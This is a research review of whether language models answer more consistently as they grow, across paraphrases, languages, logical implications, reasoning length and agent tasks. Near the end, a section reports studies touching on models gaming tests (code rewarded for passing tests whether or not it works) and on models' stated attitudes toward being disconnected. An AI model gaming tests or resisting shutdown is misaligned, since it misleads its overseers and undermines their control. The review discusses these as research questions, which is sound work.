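The gap between the first and last columns is 35 points for the smallest model and still 27 points for GPT-4.1. However, the better models are reliable on a much larger share of the questions they can get right. Qwen3 0.6B gets every wording right on only a fifth of the questions it answers correctly in at least one wording, compared with over two-thirds for GPT-4.1.

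Faghih and colleagues interpret the last column as the knowledge a model has but can't always retrieve. They argue that lucky guesses are rare on open questions, since a model could name any of thousands of cities as the capital of France. But a model that hasn't learned an answer can often narrow it down to a few candidates. If it has a 10% chance of picking the right one, and its guesses for eight wordings are independent, it has a 57% chance of being right at least once. So the column probably overstates models' knowledge, especially that of weaker models.

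If models store more facts than they reliably retrieve, showing them a question in several wordings might help. Faghih and colleagues tested this by having each model paraphrase a SimpleQA question several ways and then answer once with all the paraphrases in the prompt. Six of seven models got more questions right. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 39.4% to 41.8% and GPT-3.5's from 9.2% to 12.3%, while GPT-4o's fell from 20.9% to 18.4%.

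Much of the gain came from the models declining fewer questions. GPT-3.5's share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1's results are better evidence for the method, since its accuracy on attempted questions rose slightly, from 44% to 45%.

This method involves no voting, but Faghih and colleagues separately scored the most frequent grade across wordings. On SimpleQA, that changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by only 0.1 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 3.4. Their count can slightly understate the benefit of voting because it groups all wrong answers together, while in a real vote a right answer could beat several different wrong ones. Even so, there is little sign that asking a question in many wordings recovers much hidden knowledge.

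### Why consistency can fall before it rises

The SimpleQA column of the Qwen3 table doesn't fit the general trend, because the smallest model has the lowest mismatch rate. That model declined 90% of the questions and got none right. The 1.7B model attempted many more questions and had a mismatch rate of 21.8%. Beyond that size, the rate fell as the models grew.

Elazar and colleagues found a similar dip in versions of RoBERTa trained on different amounts of text. Consistency was 37.1% with a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data, 29.8% with ten million, 31.5% with a hundred million and 50.6% with a billion. Accuracy rose with each increase in data. The version with the least data also had fewer weights than the others, so the amount of data may not be the only cause of these differences.

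Lunardi and colleagues' U-shaped relation between accuracy and consistency is probably the same thing on a larger scale. They suggest that the weakest models capture so little of a question's meaning that rewording it can't affect their answers, but say this doesn't explain why the models whose answers change least are also wrong most often.

The format of the test may explain that. The weakest models probably picked the same option every time, and they were right about a quarter of the time, which is usually the lowest score models get on four-option questions. As a model starts to use the content of the question, it gets more answers right, but its answers also begin to depend on the wording. Consistency rises again only when the model is right often enough for its answers to different wordings to agree.

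If so, the turning point depends more on accuracy than on size. All the study's models above 15 billion parameters had an average accuracy of at least 72%, well above guessing, while the smaller models ranged from 24% to 79%. A harder test could therefore produce the same dip in much larger models.

### Do faulty paraphrases inflate the inconsistency?

A paraphrase that changes the meaning of a question makes a careful model look inconsistent, so this problem matters most for the strongest models.

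Faghih and colleagues' human annotators agreed with the automatic filter on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs. A typical problem had about eight paraphrases. If almost 8% of all paraphrases changed the meaning, and these were spread at random, nearly half of the problems would have at least one faulty paraphrase (1 − 0.924⁸ ≈ 47%). GPT-4.1 got conflicting grades on 15% of the GSM8K problems, and faulty paraphrases could account for all of them. The mismatch rate is less affected because one faulty paraphrase rarely changes the most frequent grade.

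Faghih and colleagues tested whether faulty paraphrases inflated the measured inconsistency by adding GPT-5 as a second judge and keeping only the paraphrases that both judges accepted. Agreement with people rose to about 97.7%. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. The weak models' rates barely changed. GPT-3.5's stayed at about 13%, and Qwen3 0.6B's went from 17.7% to 18.8%. So faulty paraphrases probably caused between a third and a half of the measured inconsistency in the strongest models on this benchmark, but almost none of it in the weakest. The real difference between strong and weak models is therefore larger than originally measured.

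Average accuracy on GSM8K also fell by similar amounts for very different models when Faghih and colleagues included the paraphrases. GPT-4.1 lost 4.3 points and Qwen3 0.6B lost 4.4. This would happen if a few paraphrases were unsolvable, but also if the models had memorized the original problems from their training data.

The other studies checked their paraphrases less thoroughly or in different ways:

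- Elazar and colleagues wrote or selected their templates by hand. Annotators accepted 95.5% of the pairs they judged, and Elazar and colleagues then fixed many of the remaining problems.
- Hagström and colleagues found that awkward grammar ("died at Edinburgh") made models less consistent. Overlapping answers also mattered, since a model that gives someone's birthplace as Glasgow in one sentence and Scotland in another hasn't contradicted itself, but ParaRel counts it as a contradiction.
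- Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase almost 53,000 questions, which was too many to check by hand. They point out that models gave more distinct answers as they added more paraphrases, and take this as a sign that the paraphrases were good. Bad paraphrases would have the same effect, and they agree that the paraphrases need further validation.

None of these problems seems large enough to explain the inconsistency of weaker models. But if a model contradicts itself on only 2 or 3% of questions, it makes sense to read the paraphrases before attributing the contradictions to the model.

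### The same fact in different languages

Translation is a more demanding kind of rewording, because a model may have learned a fact from text in one language and seen little or no text about it in another. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, asked models to rank about ten possible answers to each question in 17 languages. For each pair of languages, their score is a weighted average of how much the two rankings overlap in their top answer, top two, top three and so on. With ten candidates, the top answer gets about 63% of the weight. A model gets full credit for giving the same ranking in both languages, even if that ranking is wrong.

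When BLOOM, a multilingual model family, increased fivefold in size to 3 billion weights, its score on this consistency measure rose by only about 2 points, while its accuracy rose from 21% to 26%. The largest version averaged 25% for consistency. Answers tended to agree much more between languages that share a script, such as English, Spanish and Vietnamese, than between other languages.

Other researchers count answers as consistent only if they are correct, which makes consistency harder to separate from accuracy. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. For a pair of languages, they divided the number of facts a model recalls correctly in both by the number it recalls correctly in at least one.

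A larger model could score higher on this measure just by being right more often. If a model has accuracy a in both languages and its errors in one are independent of its errors in the other, its expected score is a/(2 − a). Raising accuracy from 40% to 70% would then raise the score from 0.25 to 0.54, even though knowing a fact in one language would still make the model no more likely to know it in the other.

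Liu and colleagues also offer a partial explanation for the failures. Across language pairs, consistency correlated above 0.7 with how well a model could translate the names of the people, places and things in the questions. Adding the English name to a question in another language made the answers both more accurate and more consistent. So a model may have learned a fact but fail to retrieve it when a question uses an unfamiliar form of the name.

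Inconsistency was still a problem in mid-2026. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that larger models were more accurate across six languages, but the performance of several models with over 20 billion weights still varied noticeably between languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) also found unstable answers in four newer models, including Llama 4 Maverick.

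Training on more facts only partly fixes inconsistency. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) trained models on facts in 12 languages. The method that produced the highest accuracy on questions like those in training didn't produce the highest consistency.

### How much inconsistency is left in the strongest models?

GPT-4.1's consistency on reworded questions depends mainly on how close a question is to the limit of what the model knows. With the stricter paraphrases, its mismatch rate is about 2% on grade-school maths, 9% on TruthfulQA and 14% on the obscure facts in SimpleQA. Of the SimpleQA questions it got right in the original wording, about a third received a different grade in at least one other wording.

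GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and the best current models would probably do better on the same questions. There is less evidence on newer models, and it covers other tasks. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and other models on watching a robot and scoring how well it followed an instruction. Rewording the instruction could change the score even when the robot did the same thing.

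*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) has a more reassuring result. Rewording its dilemmas caused no statistically reliable change in the overall choices of the four models tested. One dilemma is whether to bring a dog or a watercolour painting in from the rain first. The comparison used the 262 of 285 dilemmas left after two other models screened the paraphrases. But the result is an average, and many individual answers can change while the average stays the same, as with Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA.

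Accuracy on the worst paraphrase of a question also improves more slowly than accuracy on a typical one. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that expose factual errors. Stronger models generally made fewer errors on any one paraphrase, but a significant number of their correct answers still became wrong on at least one of five paraphrases. A company whose customers ask the same question in thousands of ways is more likely to encounter these errors than a user who asks it once.

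Larger models are therefore more consistent under rewording once their accuracy is well above guessing, mostly because they are right more often. Within Qwen3, the gains stop at around 14 billion weights, but that level of consistency is not a general limit, since GPT-4.1 is more consistent than the largest Qwen3 model on all four benchmarks. Rewording is a relatively easy test because the model only has to give the same answer again. When the test is whether answers to different questions fit together logically, larger models do worse on some types of logical relation.

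## When does consistency stay flat or get worse as models grow?

Larger models can be worse than smaller ones at respecting simple implications, such as that a satsuma is a fruit because it is a kind of mandarin. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested this by having twelve pretrained models complete sentences. The models came from three families and had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The smallest model in each family was the most consistent, and the largest was nearly always the least consistent.

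The test uses two databases of facts to pair a narrower fact ("a golden retriever is a dog") with a broader one that follows from it ("a golden retriever is a mammal"). A language model removed pairs that were false, ambiguous, obscure or badly worded. Two people then checked a sample of the remaining pairs and accepted at least 91% of the implication pairs in it.

To score a model on "Satsuma is a type of …", Richardson and colleagues start from the probabilities that "mandarin" and "fruit" come next. Many words can be acceptable in the same place, so they multiply each word's odds by roughly the number of plausible next words. They treat the results, p for "mandarin" and q for "fruit", as the chances that each word is acceptable. The implication fails only if "mandarin" is acceptable and "fruit" isn't, so

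probability that the implication holds = 1 − p(1 − q).

This is 75% if p and q are both one half, and a model passes if it does better than that. A similar test of transitivity uses three facts, such as "a golden retriever is a dog", "every dog is a mammal" and "a golden retriever is a mammal".

| Smallest and largest model | Passed, implication | Passed, transitivity | Average p | Average q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
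| Gemma-3, 270M and 12B | 75% → 38% | 78% → 36% | 0.53 → 0.70 | 0.70 → 0.45 |
| Llama-3, 1B and 8B | 64% → 43% | 51% → 34% | 0.73 → 0.70 | 0.66 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 80% → 60% | 76% → 55% | 0.59 → 0.65 | 0.76 → 0.62 |

The last two columns cover the implication test and show Richardson and colleagues' explanation. Larger models assign less probability to the broader conclusion, and in two of the families they also assign more to the narrower premise.

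For the satsuma, the smallest Gemma model gives "mandarin" a probability p of 0.03 and "fruit" a probability q of 0.76, so the implication holds with a probability of 99%. The largest model has a p of 0.62 and a q of 0.12, which gives 45%, and the implication fails. Yet the larger model seems to have learned more about satsumas. The smaller model is another case of empty consistency, because its p is so low that it would score at least 97% whatever its q.

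### Do token probabilities measure belief?

The probability of the next word depends on how people write as well as on what is true. "Mandarin" and "fruit" are both correct here, but only one of them can come next. Suppose a model represents both answers as correct but gives "mandarin" a probability of 80% and "fruit" 20%. The adjustment then gives a p of about 0.87 and a q of about 0.29, so the implication holds with a probability of only 39% and the model fails the test, even though it has no false beliefs about satsumas.

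A model passes whenever q is higher than p, because p(1 − q) is then less than p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter. The test therefore largely measures whether a model prefers general words to specific ones. Asking "Is a satsuma a fruit?" would be a better test of belief, and a model that fails the completion test could easily still answer yes. Richardson and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that larger models are worse reasoners overall.

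Another version of the test requires both facts to be acceptable, so a model can't pass by failing to recognise the narrower one. In this version, the decline on implication disappears for Gemma-3 (40% for the smallest model and 41% for the largest) and Qwen3 (52% and 53%), but Llama-3 still falls from 61% to 44%. The smallest Llama model already gave the narrower facts a high probability, so the larger ones had no gains on those facts to offset their lower probabilities for the broader ones.

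The original decline also appears under two other ways of adjusting the probabilities, which is reassuring because one of the paper's worked examples gives 0.58 where its formula gives 0.23. Other logical relations don't show this decline. In the negation test, a word like "dog" should be acceptable after exactly one of "a golden retriever is a" and "a golden retriever is not a". All twelve models passed only 16–23% of these examples, with little trend by size.

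### When models choose an answer

Results can look very different when researchers score the answers models choose. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI models number sequences with more than one valid continuation. The sequence 7, 11, 15, for example, continues with 19 if the rule is 4x + 3, but with another 15 if the rule is to multiply x by three and set the last two binary digits of the result to one. They asked each model for the next number and, in a separate conversation, for the rule, then checked whether the rule produced the number.

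The two answers matched 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4. Bartsch and colleagues estimate that if models with the same accuracy had picked at random among the valid answers, the two answers would have matched only 9%, 10% and 15% of the time.

This test is useful because a model could give only correct answers and still be inconsistent. Accuracy helps, since a rule that doesn't generate the original sequence counts as inconsistent, but the answers match far too often for accuracy to explain every match. A model that prefers simple rules would also pick 4x + 3 in one conversation and 19 in the other, even if nothing else connected its answers. The three models differ in training as well as capability, so the increase may not be due to scale.

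Bartsch and colleagues also examined the probabilities behind the chosen answers, but could do so only for text-davinci-003. That model usually gave the other valid continuations more probability than any wrong number. So a model can choose consistent answers while still giving substantial probability to others. If larger models know more acceptable answers, their probabilities may look less consistent even as their chosen answers become more consistent. Having more acceptable options might also help explain why some agents become less consistent with size.

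### Ignoring the word "incorrect"

Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, found a failure that affected which answers models chose. They took nine sets of questions and reversed the instructions, so that "generate the correct answer" became "generate the incorrect answer". As GPT-3 grew from 350 million to 175 billion weights, it did better on the original instructions and worse on the reversed ones. Its average score across the two versions stayed at about 50% on every task. OPT models and models trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern.

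A model that ignored the reversal would average 50% across the two tasks. It would pick the same option both times, so it would be right under one instruction exactly when it was wrong under the other, and the two accuracies would add up to 100%. Any gain in accuracy on the original task would therefore lower accuracy on the reversed one by the same amount. The larger models probably weren't getting worse at understanding negation, since the smaller ones showed no sign of understanding it either.

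Jang and colleagues suspect that the training text contains far more ordinary instructions than negated ones, and that larger models learn this bias more thoroughly, but they didn't test this. Training small models on negated prompts improved their scores on those prompts but lowered their scores on the original prompts by about as much. Three 13-year-olds who tried some of the same tasks beat the best method by an average of 31 points.

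These results are weak evidence about current models, which developers train much more heavily to follow instructions. Such trends can also reverse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models did worse, helped researchers find U-shaped trends, where performance falls as models grow and then recovers. Richardson and colleagues' flat results on negation are more recent, but the models they tested are small and were tested only on completing sentences.

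### Sensitivity to the prompt

Two studies from 2024 found that scale doesn't reliably make models less sensitive to how a prompt is written. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measured how much the probability of a model's response changes when another version of the prompt replaces the original. For prompts x₁, …, x_N with responses y₁, …, y_N, their index is the average over all pairs of

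|log( P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) )| / (length of yⱼ).

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, a version of OLMo with 7 billion weights was significantly more sensitive than one with 1 billion. On open-ended requests, the two were about equally sensitive. Llama 2 with 13 billion weights was not always less sensitive than the version with 7 billion.

Like the satsuma test, this index rewards consistency even when a model's answers carry no information. A model that gives each of four options 25% in every version of a prompt gets a perfect score of zero. A model that answers "B" both times, but with a probability of 90% in one version and 45% in the other, scores 0.69. The smaller OLMo model may have looked more stable partly because it was closer to guessing.

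In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by scoring answers. They measured the chance that answers to two versions of a prompt get different marks, which is one minus Srikanth and colleagues' P_C. They wrote 12 versions of the instructions for each of four tests. Llama 3 70B was the least sensitive model, but three Qwen1.5 models ranging from 7 to 72 billion weights were about as sensitive as each other. Llama 3 8B was also among the least sensitive models, despite its small size.

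Much of this sensitivity seems to come from the format of the task. On MMLU, changing the template around the question altered the probability of each token in Llama 2 7B's response by an average factor of about three, compared with 1.2 for rewording the question. Adding one solved example to the prompt cut the template effect by more than half. Zhuo and colleagues also found that examples helped, and that with several examples, the larger Qwen1.5 models became more stable than the smaller ones. Larger models may therefore be more consistent when the prompt makes clear what kind of answer is expected.

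### Failing the easier question

A person who can solve a hard problem can usually solve an easier version of it. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether something similar holds for several families of language models. Questions that people find easy were generally easier for the models too, but users could not safely trust even the larger, more heavily trained models at any level of difficulty. These models also gave plausible wrong answers to questions that earlier models would have avoided answering.

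Despite the paper's title, stability under rewording generally improved with scale and training, though some unstable areas remained at every level of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same faults in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They picked the examples by hand, so the collection shows that the faults still occurred but not how often.

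Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, made a more direct comparison. They wrote pairs of problems in which the harder one needs every step of the easier one and at least one more. In one pair, the easy question is how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the hard question is how many windows there are if each bedroom has two. If a model's chances of solving the easy and hard versions of pair i are aᵢ and bᵢ, its consistency score is

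Σ aᵢbᵢ / Σ bᵢ,

which is the chance that it solves an easy problem given that it has solved the harder version.

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average consistency score of 19 models, at 92%. The score also rose with size in all five families that Yang and colleagues tested at more than one size. For Llama 2, it was 66% with 7 billion weights, 71% with 13 billion and 80% with 70 billion. Contradictions of this kind became rarer as models grew, but they didn't disappear. GPT-4's mistakes on easy problems included continuing after reaching the right answer, and using Thursday's figure where the question needed Tuesday's.

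Accuracy again explains much of the improvement. GPT-4 Turbo solved 86% of the easy coding problems overall and 88% of those whose harder version it had solved, so it was about as likely to solve an easy problem whether or not we count only those cases. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 35% and 75%. Yang and colleagues also calculated where each model falls between the lowest and highest consistency they would expect at its level of accuracy. On this scale, GPT-4 Turbo gets 35% and Llama 2 70B gets 82%. The stronger model contradicts itself less often, but it is further from the highest consistency expected at its accuracy. The limits are rough estimates, so the percentages are rough too.

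### Contradictions about time and place

*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested simpler relations, such as which of two events came first or which of two US cities is further east. It asked twelve models about every pair in a set, in both orders. If a model's answers about the cities are consistent, the cities can be placed in a line from west to east that agrees with every answer. The inconsistency score is 0% when such a line exists and 100% for a model that always chooses the city named first.

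In east–west and north–south tests on 20 US cities, where lower scores mean more consistency, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights scored about 75% on both, worse than the roughly 63% of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. GPT-4o scored 0% on both. On all three sets of dates, Llama 3 8B was more consistent than DeepSeek-V2, a model twice its size. Lin and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and consistency on dates among the open models.

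The large Qwen3 model can probably put cities in order. It scored 9% on a harder test about a family tree, where GPT-4o scored 14%, but 63–73% on comparing points whose coordinates were in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 scored 51–59% on those points but about 1% or less on the real cities. These uneven results suggest that the prompt or the answer format caused errors in some models, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of size.

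Many models also made mistakes with negative longitudes, such as −82 and −91. A model that always reversed their order would produce a mirror image of the map without contradicting itself. The errors cause contradictions only when a model makes them some of the time.

### Questions with no right answer

Models become more consistent on factual questions partly because they converge on the right answer, but a personality questionnaire has no right answer. In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate 71 standard items from 1 to 5, such as whether they are "depressed, blue". They repeated the questionnaires in 250 random orders, with the models' random choice of words switched off.

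Larger models gave more stable ratings, but even those with over 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3 points. A model that rated an item 4 in nine orders out of ten and 3 in the tenth would have a standard deviation of 0.3. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. Changes this small are weak evidence for that, particularly since stability improved with scale and the researchers didn't test whether the architecture was responsible.

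Rewording the items made the ratings less stable in models with at least 50 billion weights, but had no clear effect on smaller ones. The larger group had only four models. The smaller models' ratings already varied more with the order of the questions, which may have left less room for rewording to add variation.

Ratings are much more stable when researchers repeat a test without changing it. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found very little variation across five repeats under neutral conditions. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a clinical questionnaire in 50 separate conversations. For five of the six models, total scores varied by an average of only 2–4%, but the scores were too high compared with published scores for the real cases.

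In Tosato and colleagues' tests, showing models their earlier answers made the larger models' ratings more consistent but the smaller models' ratings much less consistent. Reasoning before answering generally made ratings less stable, because a model could generate different justifications each time and reach different conclusions.

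## Do longer reasoning and longer tasks make models more consistent?

Models' mistakes vary more between runs on questions that take longer to work through, but allowing a model to reason for longer usually reduces the variation slightly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found both effects in *The Hot Mess of AI* by collecting at least 30 answers to each question. Agents that carry out long tasks are still fairly inconsistent, and larger ones are often no more consistent than smaller ones.

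### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question ten times, and the right answer is A. Write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others, so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0, 0). The error of an answer is its squared distance from the right one, which is 0 if the model chose A and 2 if it chose anything else. The ten lists also have an average, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) if the model chose A and B equally often. Then

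average error = bias² + variance,

where bias² is the squared distance from the average to the right answer, and variance is the average squared distance from each answer to the average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by average error.

| Answers in ten runs | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B every time | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| A five times, B five times | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
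| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The model in the last row is right nine times out of ten and has the highest error-incoherence, because its one mistake differs from the answer it usually gives.

The measure is easier to interpret for tasks that an agent either passes or fails. If p is the agent's success rate on a task, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence over a set of tasks is then

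Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p),

which is the chance that a failed run would have succeeded if the agent had tried again.

Since it is a share, error-incoherence can rise while a model improves in every other respect. Here are three imaginary models with ten tasks each:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks it always fails | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Tasks it fails half the time | 2 | 2 | 1 |
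| Tasks it always solves | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Overall failure rate | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Bias² | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| Variance | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Error-incoherence | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The medium model is exactly as variable as the small one but makes fewer systematic errors, so variance accounts for a larger share of its error. The large model would be the best choice of the three because it is the least variable, even though it has the highest error-incoherence.

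*The Hot Mess of AI* calls this measure "incoherence" in its conference abstract and "error-incoherence" in later versions. The newer name is better because "incoherence" can also mean that a model's probabilities or preferences break formal rules, which this measure does not test.

For their main multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the split that measures error as −log of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. They reached similar conclusions using squared distances.

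### Longer reasoning goes with less consistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all of which reason in writing before they answer. The tests were:

- MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions
- SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes bugs in real software and automatic tests check the result
- questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would object to being disconnected

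The MMLU and GPQA experiments used ten versions of the prompt, each with a different set of solved examples, and three runs of each version. Variance on those tests therefore includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as differences between identical runs.

In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average, or on coding tasks where it took more actions. On GPQA, the trend was nearly identical for Qwen3 models of every size, although the larger ones were more accurate.

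The result from Hägele and colleagues isn't just a consequence of lower accuracy. Some critics called it trivial because models reason for longer on harder questions, and anyone makes more slips on a hard problem. But more slips don't automatically mean that variance makes up a larger share of the error. If an agent had the same success rate on every task, its error-incoherence would equal that rate and would fall as the tasks got harder, whereas Hägele and colleagues found that it rose.

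### Does the reasoning cause the variation?

Hägele and colleagues compared long and short reasoning at the same difficulty by dividing the answers to each GPQA question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. The same happened on SWE-bench when they divided the runs by number of actions.

This still doesn't show that longer reasoning makes the errors vary. A critic suggested that the questions could be the cause, since a short argument might plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a longer one could lead to any of them. A model might also reason for longer because it is already uncertain, and that uncertainty would explain both the length and the variation.

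The best evidence on whether longer reasoning causes inconsistency comes from changing how much a model is allowed or told to reason. When Hägele and colleagues raised this reasoning budget on GPQA, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning caused incoherence, a bigger budget should have increased it. So unusually long reasoning is probably more a sign of an unstable answer than the cause of one.

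They suspect that larger reasoning budgets help because models get more chances to notice and correct their mistakes. As a rough test, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" while reasoning, though the word could mark hesitation as easily as correction. More frequent use had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA and was associated with higher error-incoherence on MMLU, so the test gives the idea little support.

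Averaging several answers improves consistency much more reliably. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, as theory predicts, and bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance both start at 0.2, for example, error-incoherence is 50% for single answers, 20% for averages of four, and 3% for averages of 32. But an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

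### Do larger models make more consistent mistakes?

The effect of model size on error-incoherence depends on how hard the questions are. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion weights, reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence was lower than the smaller models' on the easiest questions and higher on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions.

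Among other model families, error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions also tended to rise with size for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3. Critics pointed out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in the other four groups of questions. Reasoning length predicted Qwen3's error-incoherence much better than model size did.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the trend on easy questions. On a question where the key is wrong, a good model will give the same correct answer every time and always be marked wrong, which counts as bias. As models stop making real mistakes on easy questions, these false errors become a larger share of the total, and error-incoherence falls. Hägele and colleagues assume that the keys contain no errors.

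Hägele and colleagues also tested a toy version of goal-seeking by training small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each model then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

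All the variance here, however, came from starting the models in different places. They always took their most probable step, so the same starting point always led to the same end point. A model that always stopped one centimetre short of the target, whichever side it came from, would have almost no bias, because its misses would cancel out when averaged over all directions. Its error-incoherence would be close to 100%, even though its flaw was perfectly predictable.

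### Do inconsistent mistakes rule out a consistent goal?

Hägele and colleagues think failures of future AI systems may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

The main objection is that exam questions provide very little evidence about a model's goals. A model that always gets the same chemistry question wrong probably lacks some chemistry knowledge and needn't have an unusual goal. A model with an unwanted goal could still answer every chemistry question correctly, and then there would be no errors to reveal it.

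Critics also objected to measuring incoherence as variance's share of total error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias² of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of 99.9%, but this mostly shows that the model is almost always right. Behaviour can also vary on purpose. For example, a good poker player bluffs unpredictably while pursuing the same goal in every hand.

One of the paper's authors replied that a high share of variance would still be good news, because if such a model pursued a goal it wasn't trained on, it would be less likely to do so in the same way across runs or over time. The author also argued that trends measured in small systems often continue in large ones and are a better guide to future AI than thought experiments.

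That reply assumes that mistakes about chemistry vary for the same reasons as departures from what developers want, which nobody has shown. The questions about models' attitudes are more relevant. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on these too, and Sonnet 4 changed its answer in almost every run of one question about being disconnected. But that question had one of the highest variances in the set, and a model's quiz answers about disconnection may not match how it would act.

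Hägele and colleagues accept several of these limits. Their method needs a known right answer, so it can't measure hidden or open-ended goals. They also separate two kinds of bias, one from failing to do what training rewarded and one from rewarding the wrong thing. They expect the second kind to dominate the errors of very capable models, which would then fail consistently, if developers reward the wrong thing, for instance by rewarding code for passing tests whether or not it works. Their revised blog post also describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

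The evidence is therefore good that errors on hard questions are less repeatable, and weak that a powerful AI would lack stable goals.

### Agents over two years

Rabanser and colleagues measured how repeatable agents are over successes and failures together. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. Each model attempted every task five times on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks, which can involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

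Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and close to none on GAIA. Overall reliability is an average of consistency, robustness to changes in the task, and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rates, improved noticeably, but consistency improved little. When agents repeated a task, they tended to choose the same kinds of action in a different order, and the time and money they spent varied.

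The comparison may be slightly unfair to newer models. Rabanser and colleagues switched off random word choice wherever they could, but this wasn't possible for reasoning models. Those models therefore had a source of variation that most of the older ones lacked.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more in which one they use. Another explanation is that weak agents are consistent because they always fail. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, a page on the project's public dashboard, lists an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76 on τ-bench for that small 2024 model. The most consistent agent in Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* has an outcome consistency of 0.77 and is four times as accurate.

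Accuracy sets a minimum for this score, so the table also gives an adjusted score. If the dashboard uses the published formula, the adjusted score is the agent's kappa (its agreement between runs, corrected for chance). The table covers the five highest-ranked agents on τ-bench and in Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*. The ranking also counts how similar each agent's actions and costs are across runs, so it doesn't follow outcome consistency exactly.

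| Rank | GAIA accuracy | Outcome consistency | Adjusted | τ-bench accuracy | Outcome consistency | Adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 34.7% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 83.1% | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 20.0% | 0.72 | 0.56 | 59.2% | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 28.1% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 80.8% | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 71.5% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 32.1% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 22.0% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 72.3% | 0.58 | 0.48 |

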